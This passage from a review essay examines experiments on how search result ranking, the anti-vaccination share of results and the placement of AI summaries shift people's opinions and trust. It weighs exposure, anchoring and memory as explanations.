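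In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations with a preregistered experiment. Each of their 364 participants had a mild opinion on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. They saw one page of ten results, five on each side, and spent at least two minutes on it. The researchers compared three levels of ranking bias. In the most extreme, all five results for one side came above all five for the other.

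After the search, 70% of participants had changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, and the average change was about one point. The size of the change did not differ significantly between the three levels of bias (*p* = 0.19). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the level of bias had no effect as if it had one. Draws and colleagues concluded that giving more weight to early results is probably not what drives the search engine manipulation effect.

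However, their main measure ignored the direction of opinion change. The average movement is one point whether 100 people all move one point towards supporting zoos, or 50 move one point towards it and 50 move one point against. A biased list could therefore push people towards its favoured side without changing this average.

The researchers also reported the direction of change, in an analysis they had not preregistered. Positive numbers in the table mean people became more supportive.

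| Level of bias | Supporting pages among those clicked, supporting side first | Supporting pages among those clicked, opposing side first | Opinion change, supporting side first | Opinion change, opposing side first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderate | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

Under extreme bias, the two groups ended up 0.67 points further apart than they had started (*p* = 0.01). This result is suggestive, but it came from one of several exploratory tests, and Draws and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.006 for their planned tests. Still, the experiment does not prove that order has no effect on opinions.

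The researchers favor exposure as the explanation, meaning that people adopt the view they read most about. Participants clicked the top result about 55% of the time and those from rank 6 down about 15%, so they read the two sides unequally even when the page listed equal numbers of results for each. People who opened a larger share of supporting pages became more supportive (*r* = 0.34). Participants' starting opinions did not predict which side they clicked, so they don't seem to have been looking for agreement.

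Another comparison favours exposure over order as the explanation for opinion change. Among the 77 people who read equally from both sides, opinion change did not differ significantly between those whose list put supporting pages first and the others (*p* = 0.85). This group is too small to rule out a modest effect, and its members selected themselves by what they chose to read. Draws and colleagues also acknowledge that a balanced page may have been too weak a manipulation to produce the effect seen in earlier experiments.

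### Vaccination pages that people trusted less

Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014), in *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, changed the mix of results as well as their order. In the larger of their two experiments, 197 people spent ten minutes searching for information about vaccination. One group used ordinary Google. The others used versions in which 0, 4, 6, 8 or all 10 results on each page came from anti-vaccination sites, listed above any from health authorities and certified medical sites.

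The more anti-vaccination results people saw, the more they feared side effects and the less they acknowledged the benefits of vaccines, but the lower they rated the information on a combined measure of trust, relevance, clarity and trust in Google. They still clicked "like" in 65% of their judgements of the anti-vaccination pages, compared with 83% for the medical pages.

Allam and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's attitudes and how credible they rated the sites, and concluded that the effects were apparently independent of perceived credibility. That conclusion goes too far, because the correlation could be close to zero even if people were persuaded only by pages they trusted. Those who trusted the medical pages would become less fearful, and those who trusted the anti-vaccination pages would become more fearful. Across the whole group, high trust would go with low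 fear in some people and high fear in others, so the two patterns could cancel out.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of rank, because no group saw the same mixture with the medical results on top. But it shows that results can change beliefs while overall trust in them falls.

### Where an AI summary appears

If people can't click on search results, order can't change what they see by changing which pages they open. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 made-up results in random order, none of which could be clicked. Most participants also saw an AI-generated summary of those results, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either benefits or harms.

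The table shows average attitudes on a six-point scale, where higher means more favourable. People who saw no summary averaged 3.43.

| Summary | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed benefits | 3.74 | 3.89 |
| Stressed harms | 3.17 | 2.92 |

Summaries moved attitudes towards their own position wherever they appeared, and slightly more when they were at the top. Placement explained only about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes (η² = 0.004, *p* = 0.021), compared with about 5% for having a summary. Still, a summary at the top moved people by an average of 0.49 points and one in the middle by 0.29, relative to the group without a summary. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to eat or drink, or on which policies they supported.

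Placing the summary at the top rather than in the middle did not significantly affect trust in it (*p* = 0.943). Xu and colleagues asked about trust only if participants said they had noticed and read the summary, which 1,214 of 1,608 did. With that many ratings, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.11 standard deviations, and a *p* value so close to 1 means that the measured difference was almost zero. The effect of placement on attitudes was about 0.10 standard deviations for summaries of benefits and 0.17 for summaries of harms. Placement therefore probably affected trust less than it affected attitudes, at least among people who remembered reading the summary.

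People who distrust AI may have skipped the summary and so never rated it. The ratings would then miss any effect the top position had on their trust, whether it raised or lowered it. About 78% of people shown a summary at the top answered the trust question, compared with 73% of those shown one in the middle, so slightly more people may have read it at the top. But if summaries influenced only the people who read them, this difference would make the top position about 6% more effective, far less than the gap in attitudes.

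Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring and to the advantage of coming first, but they didn't test either explanation directly. People may also have read the top summary more carefully. Participants looked at a fixed page for only a minute or two. Someone with a real question who could open the results might rely less on the summary.

### How order can change opinions while trust stays flat

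**Exposure.** Suppose a search returns ten articles on fracking, five in favour and five against, and a reader would rate her trust in each at 3 out of 5. Each article she reads moves her opinion 0.2 points towards its side. If the favourable articles come first and she reads four, she moves 0.8 points in favour. If the opposing ones come first, she moves 0.8 points against. Reversing the list therefore changes her final opinion by 1.6 points without changing her trust ratings. If she reads all ten, her opinion ends where it began, whichever side comes first. Exposure has the most direct support of the three explanations, because Draws and colleagues recorded which side people read.

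Anchoring can distort opinions as well as ratings of later results, if people adjust too little from what they read first. Suppose one result says that cooked rice keeps for six days and another says two. A reader who moves only a quarter of the way from the first figure towards the second will settle on five days if she reads "six" first, and three if she reads "two" first. She gives the first source three times the weight of the second, but she may not know it. If a researcher asks how reliable each source is, she can sincerely rate them the same, even though the unequal weighting might look like trust.

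Rank could also change opinions by affecting what people remember. Epstein and Robertson cite a century of research showing that people remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle. They also cite an experiment in which being listed first on a ballot gained a candidate 15% more votes, even though people don't expect ballots to list the best candidate first. If the fracking reader reads all ten articles but later remembers four of the first five and only two of the last five, she will lean towards the side that came first, provided her opinion depends on what she remembers. Williams-Ceci and colleagues collected trust ratings while the results were still on the screen, so their experiments couldn't have detected an effect that appears only as people forget.

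### What flat trust ratings leave out

The number of people a page persuades depends on how many people read it and what share of them believe it. Suppose a misleading page at rank 1 has 200 readers, an accurate page at rank 8 has 50, and 30% of each page's readers believe it. The misleading page persuades 60 people and the accurate one 15. If a warning halved belief in the misleading page, it would still persuade 30 people, twice as many as the accurate page.

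How much this matters depends on whether people recognise bad information. In the 2022 experiments, blatant falsehoods got few clicks even near the top of the page. Anti-vaccination pages were harder to dismiss in the experiment by Allam and colleagues. When they made up 40% of the results, they were 52% of the pages people opened.

Clicks can also understate influence. Epstein and Li summarise their group's earlier work, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, on boxes that answer a question at the top of the search page. People who saw such a box clicked fewer results, but their opinions shifted more if the box had the same bias as the results.

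If exposure is the main cause, getting people to read more widely should help more than telling them to be suspicious. Draws and colleagues suggest balancing the viewpoints on the first page, and cite an experiment in which an alert about biased rankings reduced the effect by leading people to look at more results. But balancing viewpoints is a poor remedy when one side is wrong. In the vaccination experiment, only the group that saw no anti-vaccination pages knew significantly more than the ordinary Google users.

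It is also unclear how long the changes last. These experiments measured opinions within minutes of the search, and Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be brief. Real searchers may see similar results many times. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested repeated exposure on simulations of Google, X and Alexa with 1,488 undecided US voters. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes the combined effect as additive. These findings show that shifts can build up under controlled conditions, but not that they last for weeks in ordinary life, when people also hear the other side.
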